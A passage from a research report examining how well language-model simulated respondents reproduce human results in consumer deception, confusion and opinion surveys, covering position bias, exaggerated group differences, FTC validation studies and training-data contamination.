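| Votes differed significantly from people's | 44% of choices | 38% of choices |

Some choices had more than two options, so these agreement rates are probably better than guessing, but they are still low for a company that wants to know which design its customers prefer. GPT-5.2's advantage was too small to rule out chance. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, whose platform organisations use to run such tests with people, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison.

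For these results, the prompt described the whole audience and the model produced answers in batches of 20. When the researchers instead gave GPT-4.1 one persona per session, the votes differed significantly from people's in 91% of choices, because nearly all the personas picked the same design. That uniformity is a problem for confusion surveys, where each persona should have its own session. Batches gave more variety but tended to spread the votes too evenly, perhaps because describing a crowd in the prompt leads the model to produce disagreement.

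The models described the designs competently but often misjudged which features mattered. They praised buttons that were identical in every option, or called a purely decorative picture useful. People sometimes disliked all the options or complained about unfamiliar wording, but the models did neither.

The models in both studies are either small or no longer the newest. *PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested several larger ones on pictures of apps and websites. When asked which of two designs was better, GPT-5 agreed with human judgments 55% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 54% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

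A second test used pairs of images in which real users' behaviour had determined the winner. GPT-5 picked the winner 90% of the time when it was the second image, but only 34% of the time when it was the first. It chose correctly in both orders for 31% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Testing only with the winner second would have made the model look much more accurate than it was.

GPT-5.5 was also weak at predicting individual people's ratings of websites. It predicted the exact rating on a nine-point scale 29% of the time, compared with 24% for always guessing the most common rating. Bougie and colleagues reached 44% with their own system, trained on human answers. They work for a Toyota subsidiary and were promoting that system, but the gain suggests that pictures contain usable information that the general models miss.

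Results are somewhat better when models are compared with experts. *AUV-Bench* (2026) reports moderate agreement between leading models and professional designers on how attractive an interface is. But designers are not ordinary consumers, and confusion surveys don't measure attractiveness.

### Newer models in front of a shelf

The most recent test uses pictures of packages and gives the most encouraging results. Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, showed shelves of 12 products to Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash. These models are newer than Tsai and Lai's, but also among their makers' smaller ones. Each found a named product on more than 90% of shelves and a product with a given price on nearly all of them. In a simulated shop, a "SPECIAL" sign made synthetic shoppers buy a product 1.4 times as often, within the range of 1.37 to 1.54 measured for displays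 at two American retailers. However, the sign's meaning is written in words, unlike that of a logo's curve.

When the models chose freely, the layout of the picture influenced them far more than it influences people. Each product was labelled with a letter, which the model gave as its answer. The researchers moved the products through every position and changed the order of the letters to separate a preference for a product from a preference for its place or letter. Labelling a product A multiplied its odds of being chosen by 2.3 to 8.8. Moving a product from the bottom shelf to the top multiplied its odds by about 1.9 to 3.3, compared with 1.1 for people. When the researchers turned the picture upside down, two of the models favoured the bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image.

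Kim and colleagues can estimate these effects and remove them, which leaves the model's preference among the products. That preference may or may not match the shopper's. In a Squirt survey with a shelf of products, like the one in the barbecue-sauce case, the researcher should shuffle the positions and labels as well as the answer options.

### Look-alike packages and small print

None of these experiments measured confusion or deception, so their lessons for packaging are inferences. An imaginary cleanser called AJAR, for example, might copy the colours and layout of AJAX's tin. A hurried shopper may see the familiar colours and mistake it for AJAX. A model that reads packages well will read "AJAR" and may answer that a different company makes it. The simulated survey would then miss the shopper's confusion.

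A test could also overstate confusion. *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (2025) found that models sometimes output words for logos that contain only a symbol. A model that fills in a famous name from a shape might name the older brand more often than people would. It might also describe the tin as resembling AJAX without misidentifying its maker, and a careless coder could count that answer as confusion.

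Consumers' reactions to famous packaging may be easier to simulate than their reactions to obscure packaging. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) cites earlier research in which models captioned images accurately but often missed the inferences people draw, except for associations that were probably common in their training data. People have written far more about the best-known bottles and logos than about the label of a regional sauce.

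Small print raises the same problem as the ingredient list on Arbel's juice carton, because the model reads what many shoppers miss. Describing a hurried or short-sighted shopper in the prompt may not help much, since *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) finds that written personas rarely make models answer questions about images the way the people described would. The researcher could instead blur the disclosure for some personas, but would again need data on real shoppers to decide how many. Without such data, a simulation of the T-shirt experiment would probably overstate how well the disclaimers worked on people.

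## Differences between groups of consumers

The legally relevant misperception rate is sometimes the rate within a particular group rather than among all consumers. The US Federal Trade Commission judges an advertisement aimed at a particular group, such as children or older people, by its effect on reasonable members of that group. In trademark cases, the relevant group is usually the potential buyers of one product. A simulation can match the overall rate exactly and still be wrong for every group, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

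Suppose an advertisement for a food supplement misleads 15% of buyers under 65 and 40% of older buyers, who make up two fifths of the total. The overall rate is 25%, and three very different simulations could match it:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15% | 40% | 25% |
| Simulation A | 5% | 55% | 25% |
| Simulation B | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Simulation C | 35% | 10% | 25% |

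If the company aims the advertisement at older people, the relevant figure is 40%, compared with 55%, 25% and 10% in the simulations.

Errors partly cancel like this in real tests. Pew Research Center found that its synthetic respondents had an average error of 12.4 percentage points overall, but 13.6 points for Democrats and 16.1 for Republicans. The error was also larger for Black adults (15.1) than for White adults (12.5). Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in the answer, reports in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* an error of 6.6 points overall, but between 10.4 and 13.8 points for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

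Human surveys contain few members of each group, which makes simulation especially tempting for studying groups. In a survey of 400 supplement buyers, about 160 would be 65 or over, and a rate of 40% among them would have a margin of error of 7.6 percentage points. A researcher could simulate 10,000 older buyers instead, but the larger sample would not reduce the model's error about older people.

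### Predicting answers from demographics

Chen and colleagues examined group differences in two large surveys of attitudes and values. They used ten questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as abortion, gun permits and confidence in banks, with data from 14,704 Americans. They also used 16 questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as religion, immigration and corruption, with data from 91,774 people in 63 countries.

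For each question, four models received the demographic details of about 100 of these people and predicted their answers. The models gave a single answer under one prompt and the probability of each option under another. The researchers compared the predictions with a lookup table of each demographic group's most common answer, which they built from half of the human data and tested on people from the other half.

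The table shows how often the single-answer predictions were exactly right. It also gives each model's median stereotyping index, a measure of exaggerated differences between groups. The next part explains this index.

| | US: correct | US: index | 63 countries: correct | 63 countries: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | – | 38.8% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 0.048 | 17.0% | 0.087 |
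| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 0.081 | 23.6% | 0.107 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 0.026 | 17.9% | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 0.051 | 24.9% | 0.136 |

When asked for probabilities, Sonnet matched the lookup table's 58.9% on the American questions, but no model beat the table. A regression using the same demographics reached 62.2%. Many of the international questions had ten-point scales, where an exact match is hard, and the models' shortfall looks smaller when near misses get credit. The best model was off by 1.83 scale points on average, compared with 1.74 for the table.

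### The stereotyping index

A model can predict individuals badly and still describe groups well, so Chen and colleagues also measured how strongly a trait such as political leaning predicts the answers. They used η², the share of variation in the answers that the trait explains, as in the logo experiments. The stereotyping index is the model's η² minus people's η², so a positive index means the model exaggerates how much the trait matters.

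In the supplement example, age explains 8% of the variation among people and 32% in Simulation A, giving it an index of +0.24. Simulation B has no age difference and scores −0.08. Simulation C scores zero even though it reverses the age difference, because η² ignores direction. An index near zero is therefore not enough to show that a simulation correctly identifies who is misled.

Among Americans, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. The share with a great deal of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. In a model's answers, political views explained up to about 67%. On whether men should earn the money while women look after the home, political views explained about 10% of the variation among people and 60% to 69% in the models.

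These are extreme cases, and the medians in the table are much lower. A figure of 67% is far too high for chance to explain, but chance may account for a good part of the medians, because the model figures come from only about 100 personas per question. If 100 personas belong to seven political groups and politics makes no difference to their answers, η² will still average about (7 − 1)/(100 − 1), or 0.06 (6%). The human figures have almost none of this bias because they come from thousands of people.

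Using a larger model didn't help. In the Claude and Llama families, the larger model had the higher index in both surveys. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large American political survey and also found weaknesses in subgroup analysis.

### Picking the wrong group

Companies often use surveys to find the group that holds an attitude most strongly. Chen and colleagues found that a company using single answers from Sonnet for this would have picked the wrong group in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. In the models' answers, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically two to four times as large as among people, though the median for individual models ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times.

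The researchers counted a split between groups as invented if the groups differed by at most 10 percentage points among real people but by at least 25 in the model's answers. This happened in 28% of Sonnet's international comparisons and up to 41% for other models. For example, on whether government should take more responsibility for providing for people, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while the model's education groups differed by 74.

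Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. Picking the wrong group matters little if the groups barely differ, and a random choice among seven groups would be wrong six times out of seven. Small samples also exaggerate the gap between the highest and lowest groups. But the 74-point gap has a 95% interval of 60 to 86 points, so sampling error doesn't explain it. A regulator who got such a result from a simulated deception survey might design a warning for less educated buyers even though the advertisement misleads everyone equally.

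### How uniform groups end up far apart

An older criticism of synthetic respondents is that they flatten groups, which can mean that the members of a group are too alike or that the groups are too similar to each other. The first kind of flattening is compatible with exaggerating the differences between groups, because members who are too alike can make those differences look larger.

Take two groups of equal size whose average answers differ by 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.7 within each group. The formula from the logo experiments gives

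η² = 0.2² / (0.2² + 4 × 0.7²) = 0.02

so group membership explains 2% of the variation. If a model reproduces both averages perfectly but its standard deviation within each group is only 0.07, η² rises to 0.67. The trait now seems to explain two thirds of the variation, although the averages haven't moved.

This uniformity isn't surprising, since the model can't distinguish between personas with the same demographics. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of two 67-year-old white women, one of whom eats 800 calories a day and the other 2,200, a difference the model can't infer from their profiles.

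On a yes/no question, a model that always gives the typical answer can exaggerate the gap between groups. If 45% of one group and 55% of another agree with a statement, the model's answers will show 0% agreement in the first group and 100% in the second, turning a gap of 10 points into one of 100. Such a model can also erase a gap. In the supplement example, the typical buyer in both age groups is not misled, so the simulated misperception rate would be zero for both. Misperception rates are often below 50%, so a simulated deception survey may be more likely to miss a group difference than to invent one.

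Pew's results contain both kinds of error. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and to make some answers nearly universal. *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), also from Pew, reports that all of GPT-5.1's synthetic respondents were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 69% of real adults and 70% of Claude Opus 4.6's synthetic respondents. GPT-5.1's respondents therefore showed no differences between groups on this question.

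A model may also exaggerate a difference between groups because its information is out of date, rather than because it is stereotyping them. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), 72% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats approved of Donald Trump's performance in January 2026. The synthetic figures were 88% and 7%, a gap of 81 points instead of 66. But 84% of real Republicans had approved a year earlier, so the model may partly have been relying on old information. A persona could be out of date about a brand in the same way, for example after a scandal or a change of packaging.

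### Better results for the population as a whole

Chen and colleagues found that the models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well when the prompt asked for probabilities. On the American questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was between 0.011 and 0.023 with probabilities, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers. On the international questions, it fell from between 0.23 and 0.38 to about 0.04 for the models that reliably followed the instructions. Llama 3.1 8B didn't, as 85% of its replies to these questions were unusable.

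*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites a study in which models were more accurate when they stated a group's distribution directly than when they produced 30 separate answers. For a deception survey, the prompt could ask what share of buyers over 65 would take a given message from a label. That would avoid getting only the typical answer, but the model would be judging how others react, and an accurate overall distribution wouldn't guarantee accurate results for each group. Sonnet's index on the American questions was actually slightly higher with probabilities (0.104) than with single answers (0.081).

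Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to these questions and to prompts that give only demographics. They say that richer personas, examples of real answers or further training could produce better results, and that stated opinions are not behaviour. An even larger limit for deception and confusion surveys is that the people surveyed did not look at a label or an advertisement. Attitudes and values have no right answer, whereas misperceptions depend on what people notice and already know. Political views might matter a great deal for attitudes and hardly at all for misperceptions.

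### When models make groups too similar

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found that models mostly made groups' answers too similar. The study used American responses to a Pew survey about economic inequality and an international survey about national identity. Each prompt contained eight of a person's earlier answers and, in the main version, 15 demographic details. For pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least 5 percentage points, the researchers checked whether the models reproduced the difference.

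In the Pew survey, the median of the 11 open models reproduced 42% of these differences. When it failed to reproduce one, the simulated difference was mostly in the right direction but too small. The typical simulated difference was about a fifth the size of the human one. For instance, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a government priority, but seven of the models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

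The models reproduced 76% of the differences between groups in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes. They reversed some differences in attitudes. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but in seven models' answers, atheists were more likely to say so. Larger models did better than smaller ones in this study, but even the best reproduced only about 60% of the differences in the Pew survey, compared with 82% for a regression trained on people's answers.

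This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, at least partly because the two studies counted different things. Wang and colleagues considered only pairs of groups that really differed, so their main measures could not detect whether a model invented a difference where none existed. Chen and colleagues included questions on which people barely differed, where a model can exaggerate the difference much more than it can understate it. How the answers were elicited probably matters too. Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the open models assigned to each option, so a small preference for one answer didn't turn into a unanimous vote. The models and the personas also differed.

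In another experiment, the researchers combined each person's earlier answers with someone else's demographic profile. In reality, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own investments such as stocks than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the model's answers, the gap was 51 points when the researchers grouped them by the income in the prompt, but only 2 points when they grouped them by the person's real income. The model relied on the income in the prompt and inferred almost nothing about income from the person's own answers.

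If a model treats "aged 72" in the same way, its results for older buyers may reflect what people write about older consumers rather than how older consumers read this advertisement. The model could correctly show that older people are easier to mislead on average and still be wrong about an advertisement that uses slang and mainly confuses the young. Checking only whether a simulation reproduces well-known group differences would not reveal this error.

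### Predictions made before the survey

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. The researchers built 1,271 personas from people who had answered a 2025 survey in and around Baltimore, and each persona included that person's answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then predicted the answers to 22 questions that were new in 2026. The researchers registered the predictions before the 2026 survey began, so the model could not have memorised the results.

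They tested whether the model could rank the questions by how much, and in which direction, two groups would differ. The human ranking contains sampling error, so the table gives two correlations. The first is between the model and a random half of the 2026 respondents, and the second is between that half and the remaining respondents.

| Groups compared | Model and half of the people | Two halves of the people |
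|---|---|---|
| City and county residents | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.03 | 0.35 |

For city and county residents, the model did nearly as well as a second sample of people. It failed for conservatives and liberals, but those two groups hardly differed on these questions, which were mostly about everyday matters such as local businesses and travel.

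A company with 22 draft labels could use such a ranking to decide which ones to test on older buyers first, but not to estimate how many older buyers each label misleads, because a model can rank differences correctly and still get their sizes wrong. The simulated answers also varied too little, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 for people. Few companies have 258 earlier answers from each customer.

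Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found that differences between simulated groups were about the same size as those between real employees. They had 37 models complete a questionnaire about work as if they were particular Lithuanian employees, then changed a single detail in the profile. Changing whether the person was a manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, while real managers and other staff differed by 0.46. For education, the figures were 0.33 and 0.44. The human differences are imprecise because they come from only 263 employees.

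In the same study, the models' answers moved by an average of 0.26 points per question when they answered in English instead of Lithuanian. A company comparing how a label misleads Spanish-speaking and English-speaking shoppers could therefore see a difference that comes from the language of the prompt. Prompting every persona in English would avoid this, but real Spanish-speaking shoppers might understand the label differently from a persona that reads it in English.

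### Jurors reading a confession

In deception surveys, people react to something they have just seen. An experiment with mock jurors is closer to this than the attitude surveys are. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, had about 1,200 Americans read a confession by a man on trial for robbery. Each read one of four versions, which differed in how clearly the confession pointed to the man's co-defendant, and rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely it made them to find the co-defendant guilty. Three models then rated the same confessions using the participants' demographic profiles.

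GPT-4.1's ratings were only 0.04 points too low on average, but they were 0.47 points too high for Hispanic jurors and 0.35 points too low for Black jurors. This pattern resembles the supplement example. But with only 113 Hispanic jurors, the margin of error for that group is about 0.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

In the version that named the co-defendant, GPT-4.1 gave a 9 to all 46 Black jurors, all 33 whose highest qualification was a high-school diploma and all 64 with incomes between $50,000 and $75,000. That such different groups all received the same rating suggests the model gave nearly everyone a 9, which is a simpler explanation than Harrington and Stillwell's view that it let identity determine the rating. In two of the vaguer versions, Claude Sonnet 4's average rating was nearly the same at every level of education, between 1.73 and 1.98. Here the persona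 seems to have had too little effect, as it did when Tsai and Lai's models rated logos.

So models may exaggerate how much a trait matters when people often write about its connection to the question, as with politics and trust in institutions, and ignore the trait otherwise. That would also fit the results for health claims, where personas' beliefs followed their trust in science much too closely. If this hypothesis is right, a simulation could show a false political divide over a vaccine advertisement and miss a real age difference in reading the small print on a phone contract.

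Some groups that consumer law tries to protect may be particularly hard to simulate. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* summarises research by Peng and colleagues in which digital twins tended to be more accurate for people with high education and income. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* cites earlier work in which models, by default, matched the opinions of people aged 65 or over among the least well of any group. The juror experiment had mixed results. Claude's average error was larger for people earning under $25,000 than for those earning at least $100,000 (3.69 and 3.34 points), but Gemini's was smaller (2.73 and 3.15).

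Subtracting a control group's rate would remove the effect of a stereotype that influenced answers about both labels equally, but not the effect of one that the model applied only to the disputed label.

Checking the simulated net rates for separate groups against people would require a large survey. With 100 people in each of four cells (older and younger buyers, in the test and control groups) and misperception rates of about 20%, the margin of error for the difference between the two net rates is

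1.96 × √(4 × 0.2 × 0.8/100) ≈ 0.16

or about 16 points. A survey of 400 people could therefore show the same net rate for older and younger buyers when the advertisement's real effect on them differed by 15 points, and a simulation that wrongly treated the two groups alike would appear to be correct.

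## Choosing human surveys for a validation set

To check a simulation's misperception rates, a researcher has to compare them with the rates found in completed human surveys. These surveys make up the validation set, and they should resemble the ones the simulation is meant to replace. No ready-made set seems to exist for deception and confusion, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has published several consumer studies that could go into one.

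### The exact advertisement and questions

*Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an “Up To” Savings Claim* (Hastak and Murphy, 2012), a study for the FTC, tested whether people overlook the words "up to". Interviewers in five shopping malls showed 360 homeowners an advertisement for replacement windows. One version promised savings of up to 47% on heating and cooling bills, and another left out "up to". A third kept the words and added a box saying that the average owner saves about 25%.

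The published report reproduces the three advertisements and the full questionnaire, including the interviewer instructions. Simulating the survey requires all of this, because details of the procedure affect the rates. The interviewers took the advertisement away before asking questions, so people answered from memory. Sixteen of the 360 could not identify the product and brand, even with a list to choose from, and the researchers dropped them. Among the 114 who remained in the "up to" group, only 80.7% said the advertisement mentioned how much they would save, although it did so in large capital letters. A synthetic respondent with the advertisement still in its prompt would rarely miss this statement.

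The order of the questions matters too. The main question was how many users could expect to save about 47%, and 48.2% of the "up to" group (55 of 114 people) answered half or more. But the interviewers asked it only of people who had already mentioned the 47% figure, at most 82 of the 114, so the share among those who heard the question was at least 67%. The 48.2% is not comparable with the result of asking every persona, because its denominator includes people who were never asked the question.

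### Results for both groups

All three versions contained the 47% claim, so the study has no ordinary net rate. Hastak and Murphy used a different correction for one belief, that the company had tested its savings claim. They subtracted the average agreement with two unsupported statements, that the windows came with free installation and that they were burglar-proof. This reduced the figure from 60.8% to 45.8%.

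The FTC's *Consumer Perception of “Recycled Content” and “Organic” Claims* (2016) has proper control groups and a much larger sample, 8,015 adults from online panels. Some respondents read about an "organic" shampoo, mattress or dry-cleaning service containing a small amount of material from a man-made chemical process. Depending on the amount, 29% to 35% said that "organic" did not describe the product accurately, compared with 6% in the control group, where the product contained no such material.

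In the other half of the study, respondents judged whether "Made with Recycled Content" was accurate for products made from manufacturing scraps. Between 9% and 17% said it wasn't, compared with 3% when the material came from consumers' collection bins. FTC staff considered these differences of 6 to 14 points too small to matter in practice.

The validation set should record the rates for the test and control groups separately, not just the net rate. The FTC study has some answers that a capable model would probably never give. For example, 44% of people agreed that a product made entirely from newly harvested raw material, such as wood pulp, was "Made with Recycled Content". FTC staff suspected inattention, confusion or a habit of agreeing. These also affect real deception surveys, so a simulation that leaves them out will give different rates.

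The staff acknowledge that the main questions in this study do not directly measure deception. Someone may reject "organic" because of how they think companies ought to use the word, without having been misled by it. A closer measure is the question of whether the wording on a product implied that it met some government standard. For shampoo, 37% of respondents said yes for "organic" and 11% for "Refreshing Scent". For mattresses, 34% said yes for "organic" and 12% for "Soft and Comfortable".

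A third study, the FTC's *An Exploration of Consumers’ Advertising Recognition in the Contexts of Search Engines* (2017), tested whether people recognise advertisements. In a laboratory, 48 people looked at search results and news pages on a computer or phone and said what they were thinking. For each page, half saw the version that had appeared online and half saw one with clearer advertising labels. The moderator avoided asking whether anything was an advertisement until the last set of pages. Coders judged from the comments whether participants had recognised the advertisements.

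| Study | People | Main rates | Published material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastak and Murphy, windows | 344, about 115 per version | Half or more of users would save about 47%: 48.2% with "up to", 40.9% without | Advertisements, questionnaire, group results |
| FTC, "organic" | 8,015, about 775 per main scenario | Claim inaccurate: 29–35%, control 6% | Questionnaire, group results, profile of the sample |
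| FTC, "recycled" | Same people, about 570 per main scenario | Claim inaccurate: 9–17%, control 3% | Same |
| FTC, advertising labels | 48, with 24 per version | Advertisements recognised: about 47% with original labels, 68% with clearer ones | Page images, questionnaire, coding instructions |

The study of advertising labels is the weakest of these for validation. With 24 people, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of 20 points, so only the average over many advertisements is informative. For search advertisements, about three quarters of the improvement came from a drop in answers the coders found unclear, so part of it may only reflect easier coding.

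### Individual answers

The published tables give results for whole groups. To check a subgroup pattern, a researcher needs a file with one row per person, showing their age and other characteristics, the version they saw and all their answers. The researcher could also use it to recode the free-text answers or follow each person through the questionnaire. The FTC or its contractors may still have the files, and asking for them would cost far less than running a new survey.

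A file is only useful for this if the groups are large enough. Suppose a researcher obtained the "organic" data and divided each group into equal halves of older and younger people, about 388 in each. With misperception rates of 6% in the control group and 30% in the test group, the margin of error for the difference between the two net rates would be

1.96 × √[2 × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.30 × 0.70)/388] ≈ 0.073

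or about 7 points. In the windows study, each half would have about 57 people, and with rates near 45% the equivalent margin would be 26 points. The "organic" survey could therefore expose a simulation that got a moderate age difference wrong, while the windows survey could expose only enormous errors.

### Surveys that found little deception

If every survey in the set found a strong effect, a model that rates everything as misleading would score well. This is a realistic danger. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a rerun of 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people.

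Suppose a company used a single model with both of these rates to screen 100 labels, half of them misleading. The model would flag about 41 of the 50 misleading labels and 42 of the 50 harmless ones, so its flags would not help the company tell the two apart. If the validation set contained only misleading labels, the company would see the 81% detection rate but not the false flags.

A survey that found no significant effect may still have tested a misleading claim. Removing "up to" from the windows advertisement lowered by 7.3 points the share of people who expected half or more of users to save 47%. The margin of error was about 13 points, so the real effect could be zero or quite large. The recycling study is more precise, with about 570 people per group and a margin of error of about 4 points. Changing the claim to "Pre-Consumer" or "Post-Industrial" recycled content reduced the share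 who called it inaccurate by less than 5 points in every scenario, so a good simulation should find little or no effect there.

The box about average savings would be an even harder test for a model. It contradicted the impression that most owners save 47%, yet 46.1% of the people who saw it still said that, according to the advertisement, half or more of users could expect to save that much. Only 30 of the 115 people in this group remembered that the box mentioned 25%, and 43% of those 30 gave the same answer. The box did affect some other answers. For example, the share who personally thought that average savings would be between 45% and 50% fell from 40.4% to 26.1%. A model that reads the box carefully would probably change all its answers.

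### Who paid for the survey

Surveys from lawsuits are useful because they concern real disputes, sample likely buyers and usually have control groups, and because the other side's expert has looked for mistakes. But one of the parties paid for each survey, and a company that dislikes the result of its own survey has little reason to show it to the court.

Selective disclosure would distort a validation set even if every expert were honest. Suppose a label's true net rate is 15 points and surveys of it have a standard error of 4 points. If trademark owners disclose only results above 15, the disclosed results will average about 15 + 0.8 × 4, or 18 points. A simulation that gave the correct 15 would appear 3 points too low, and adjusting it to fit the court surveys would make it worse. Defendants have the opposite incentive, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel. The experts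 also choose the control, which can move a net rate by tens of points, as the dispute between PNC and Plaid showed.

Government agencies also have views on the questions they survey. In its press release about the windows study, the FTC said that the results reinforced its existing view of "up to" claims. But agencies sometimes announce a survey before they have any results, which makes unwelcome results harder to withhold. FTC (2014) described the "organic" and "recycled" study in November 2014, two months before the fieldwork began. The agency then published the recycling results even though they gave it no reason to change its guidance.

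For trademark confusion, academic experiments are probably the best place to start, since none of the three FTC studies covers it. The litigated surveys that Beebe and colleagues reran had no control groups, so their second T-shirt experiment is more useful. A simulation would have to reproduce how much each disclaimer reduced confusion on an otherwise identical page. But academic work has its own selection problem, because journals prefer striking results.

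A researcher could reasonably build the set mainly from government and academic surveys and report results for court surveys separately. The researcher should write down the inclusion rules before running any model, then include every survey that meets them. Litigation consultancies could help a great deal by contributing all the surveys they ran in a given period, including those their clients never used.

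The set also needs variety, since a model that does well on shampoo claims may not do well on loan contracts. A list of studies from the FTC covers mortgages, life insurance, dietary supplements and health claims for food, and includes the survey materials for some of them. But the studies date from 1979 to 2004, and consumers have changed since. If a model's answers differed from the life-insurance results, nobody could tell whether the model was wrong or the results were out of date. Repeating a few of the old surveys with new respondents would help show which.

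### Seventy experiments

The best existing example of such a collection is the set of 70 survey experiments that Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled for *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The experiments used nationally representative samples of Americans, and the original researchers had preregistered them, recording their plans in advance. The final version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

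GPT-4 read the materials from each experiment and predicted how people with various backgrounds would respond. The predicted effect was the average prediction for one condition minus the average for another, much as an expert calculates a net rate. In the working paper, predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as good as that of people's forecasts.

The archive included experiments that had not been published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* reports, in a summary of the earlier version, that the correlation was similarly high for these experiments.

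Memory therefore can't explain most of the model's success. But according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the correlations were low for field experiments and for differences in effect between groups, such as men and women.

GPT-4 also systematically overestimated effect sizes, an error that a correlation doesn't reveal. If a model doubled every net rate, the 6 to 14 points in the recycling study would become 12 to 28, and an effect that FTC staff dismissed would look like grounds for new guidance.

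The final version added 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower for these studies, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters. A method that does well on one kind of experiment may therefore do worse on another. None of these archives was designed to test whether an advertisement misled anyone.

### Surveys the model may have seen

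The easiest surveys to collect are often the ones most likely to be described in a model's training data. For their test of logos and pictures, Tsai and Lai chose experiments from leading marketing journals with publicly available images and an established citation record before 2020. The six articles had between 67 and 380 citations each. These rules produced well-known benchmarks but favoured results that could have appeared many times in the training data. The FTC studies have the same weakness. For the windows advertisement, the press release alone would be enough to reveal the direction of the result.

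Using unpublished surveys is the most direct way to avoid testing a model on surveys it saw in training. Companies and litigation consultancies have many, although they may need their clients' permission to share them. The researcher should also check that the model's provider won't train on the prompts, or the test could contaminate the surveys.

Another option is to use surveys fielded after the model's training cutoff. The model must then have no access to web search, and the researcher should record its exact version, because an update may bring a later cutoff. In a court case, the complaint may have been filed before the cutoff and may explain in detail how the label misleads people, so checking the survey's date is not enough. Bafna and colleagues used the strongest safeguard, which was to register their predictions before the human survey began.

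Once the results of surveys chosen this way are public, the next model may be trained on them, so the validation set needs new surveys regularly.

A researcher with only published surveys can change the brands and figures, for example by renaming the windows and promising savings of 43% instead of 47%. People would probably answer much as before, so a large change in the model's answers would suggest that it had recognised the original. The model could also be reacting to a trivial change in the prompt, like the ones Mohammadi found, so the researcher should compare the result with the effect of harmless rewording. Unchanged answers are only weak reassurance, because a model might recognise the study despite the new name.

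Altering names works badly for confusion surveys. People connected the T-shirt with Notre Dame because they knew the university, so an invented university would remove the cause of the confusion. The model should know famous brands, as consumers do, but not how many people the survey found to be confused.

### Keeping whole surveys apart

Researchers often adjust a simulation before testing it, for instance by rewriting the prompt, choosing among models or training one on human answers. They then need to test it on surveys that played no part in the adjustment, not just on new respondents from the same surveys.

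Suppose 400 people see a label and 30% misread it. A researcher uses 200 of them to develop the simulation and the other 200 to test it. A "method" that simply repeats the rate from the first half, without looking at the label, would have an error with a standard deviation of only

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/200) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 points. It would look excellent and be useless for the next label, for which no human answers exist.

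Centaur's developers tested their language model, which was trained on psychology experiments, on both new participants and new experiments. Hullman and colleagues note that only the new experiments test it outside the sample. Data used to adjust a method by hand is also part of the sample, as when Maier and colleagues adjusted their reference statements.

Closely related surveys should go on the same side of the split between development and validation. For example, the main "organic" question had nine descriptions for each of three products. All 27 combinations shared the same wording and source of respondents, and the rates hardly differed between products, so predicting one combination would be easy if the other 26 were used in development. Surveys from opposing parties in the same lawsuit should also stay together. If the company wants to use the simulation for a new type of product,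 the researcher should hold out every survey about at least one product type.

The number of independent surveys matters more than the number of respondents. Suppose a simulation gives acceptable results on all 20 surveys held back for the final test. If those surveys were a random sample of the ones the simulation would later replace, its failure rate on that larger group could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, at 95% confidence. With 60 surveys and no failures, the limit would be about 5%. Real validation sets are not random samples, so these figures are optimistic. The researcher should look at the final test surveys only once, since using them to choose the best of several versions would turn them into development data.

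### Statements by chatbots

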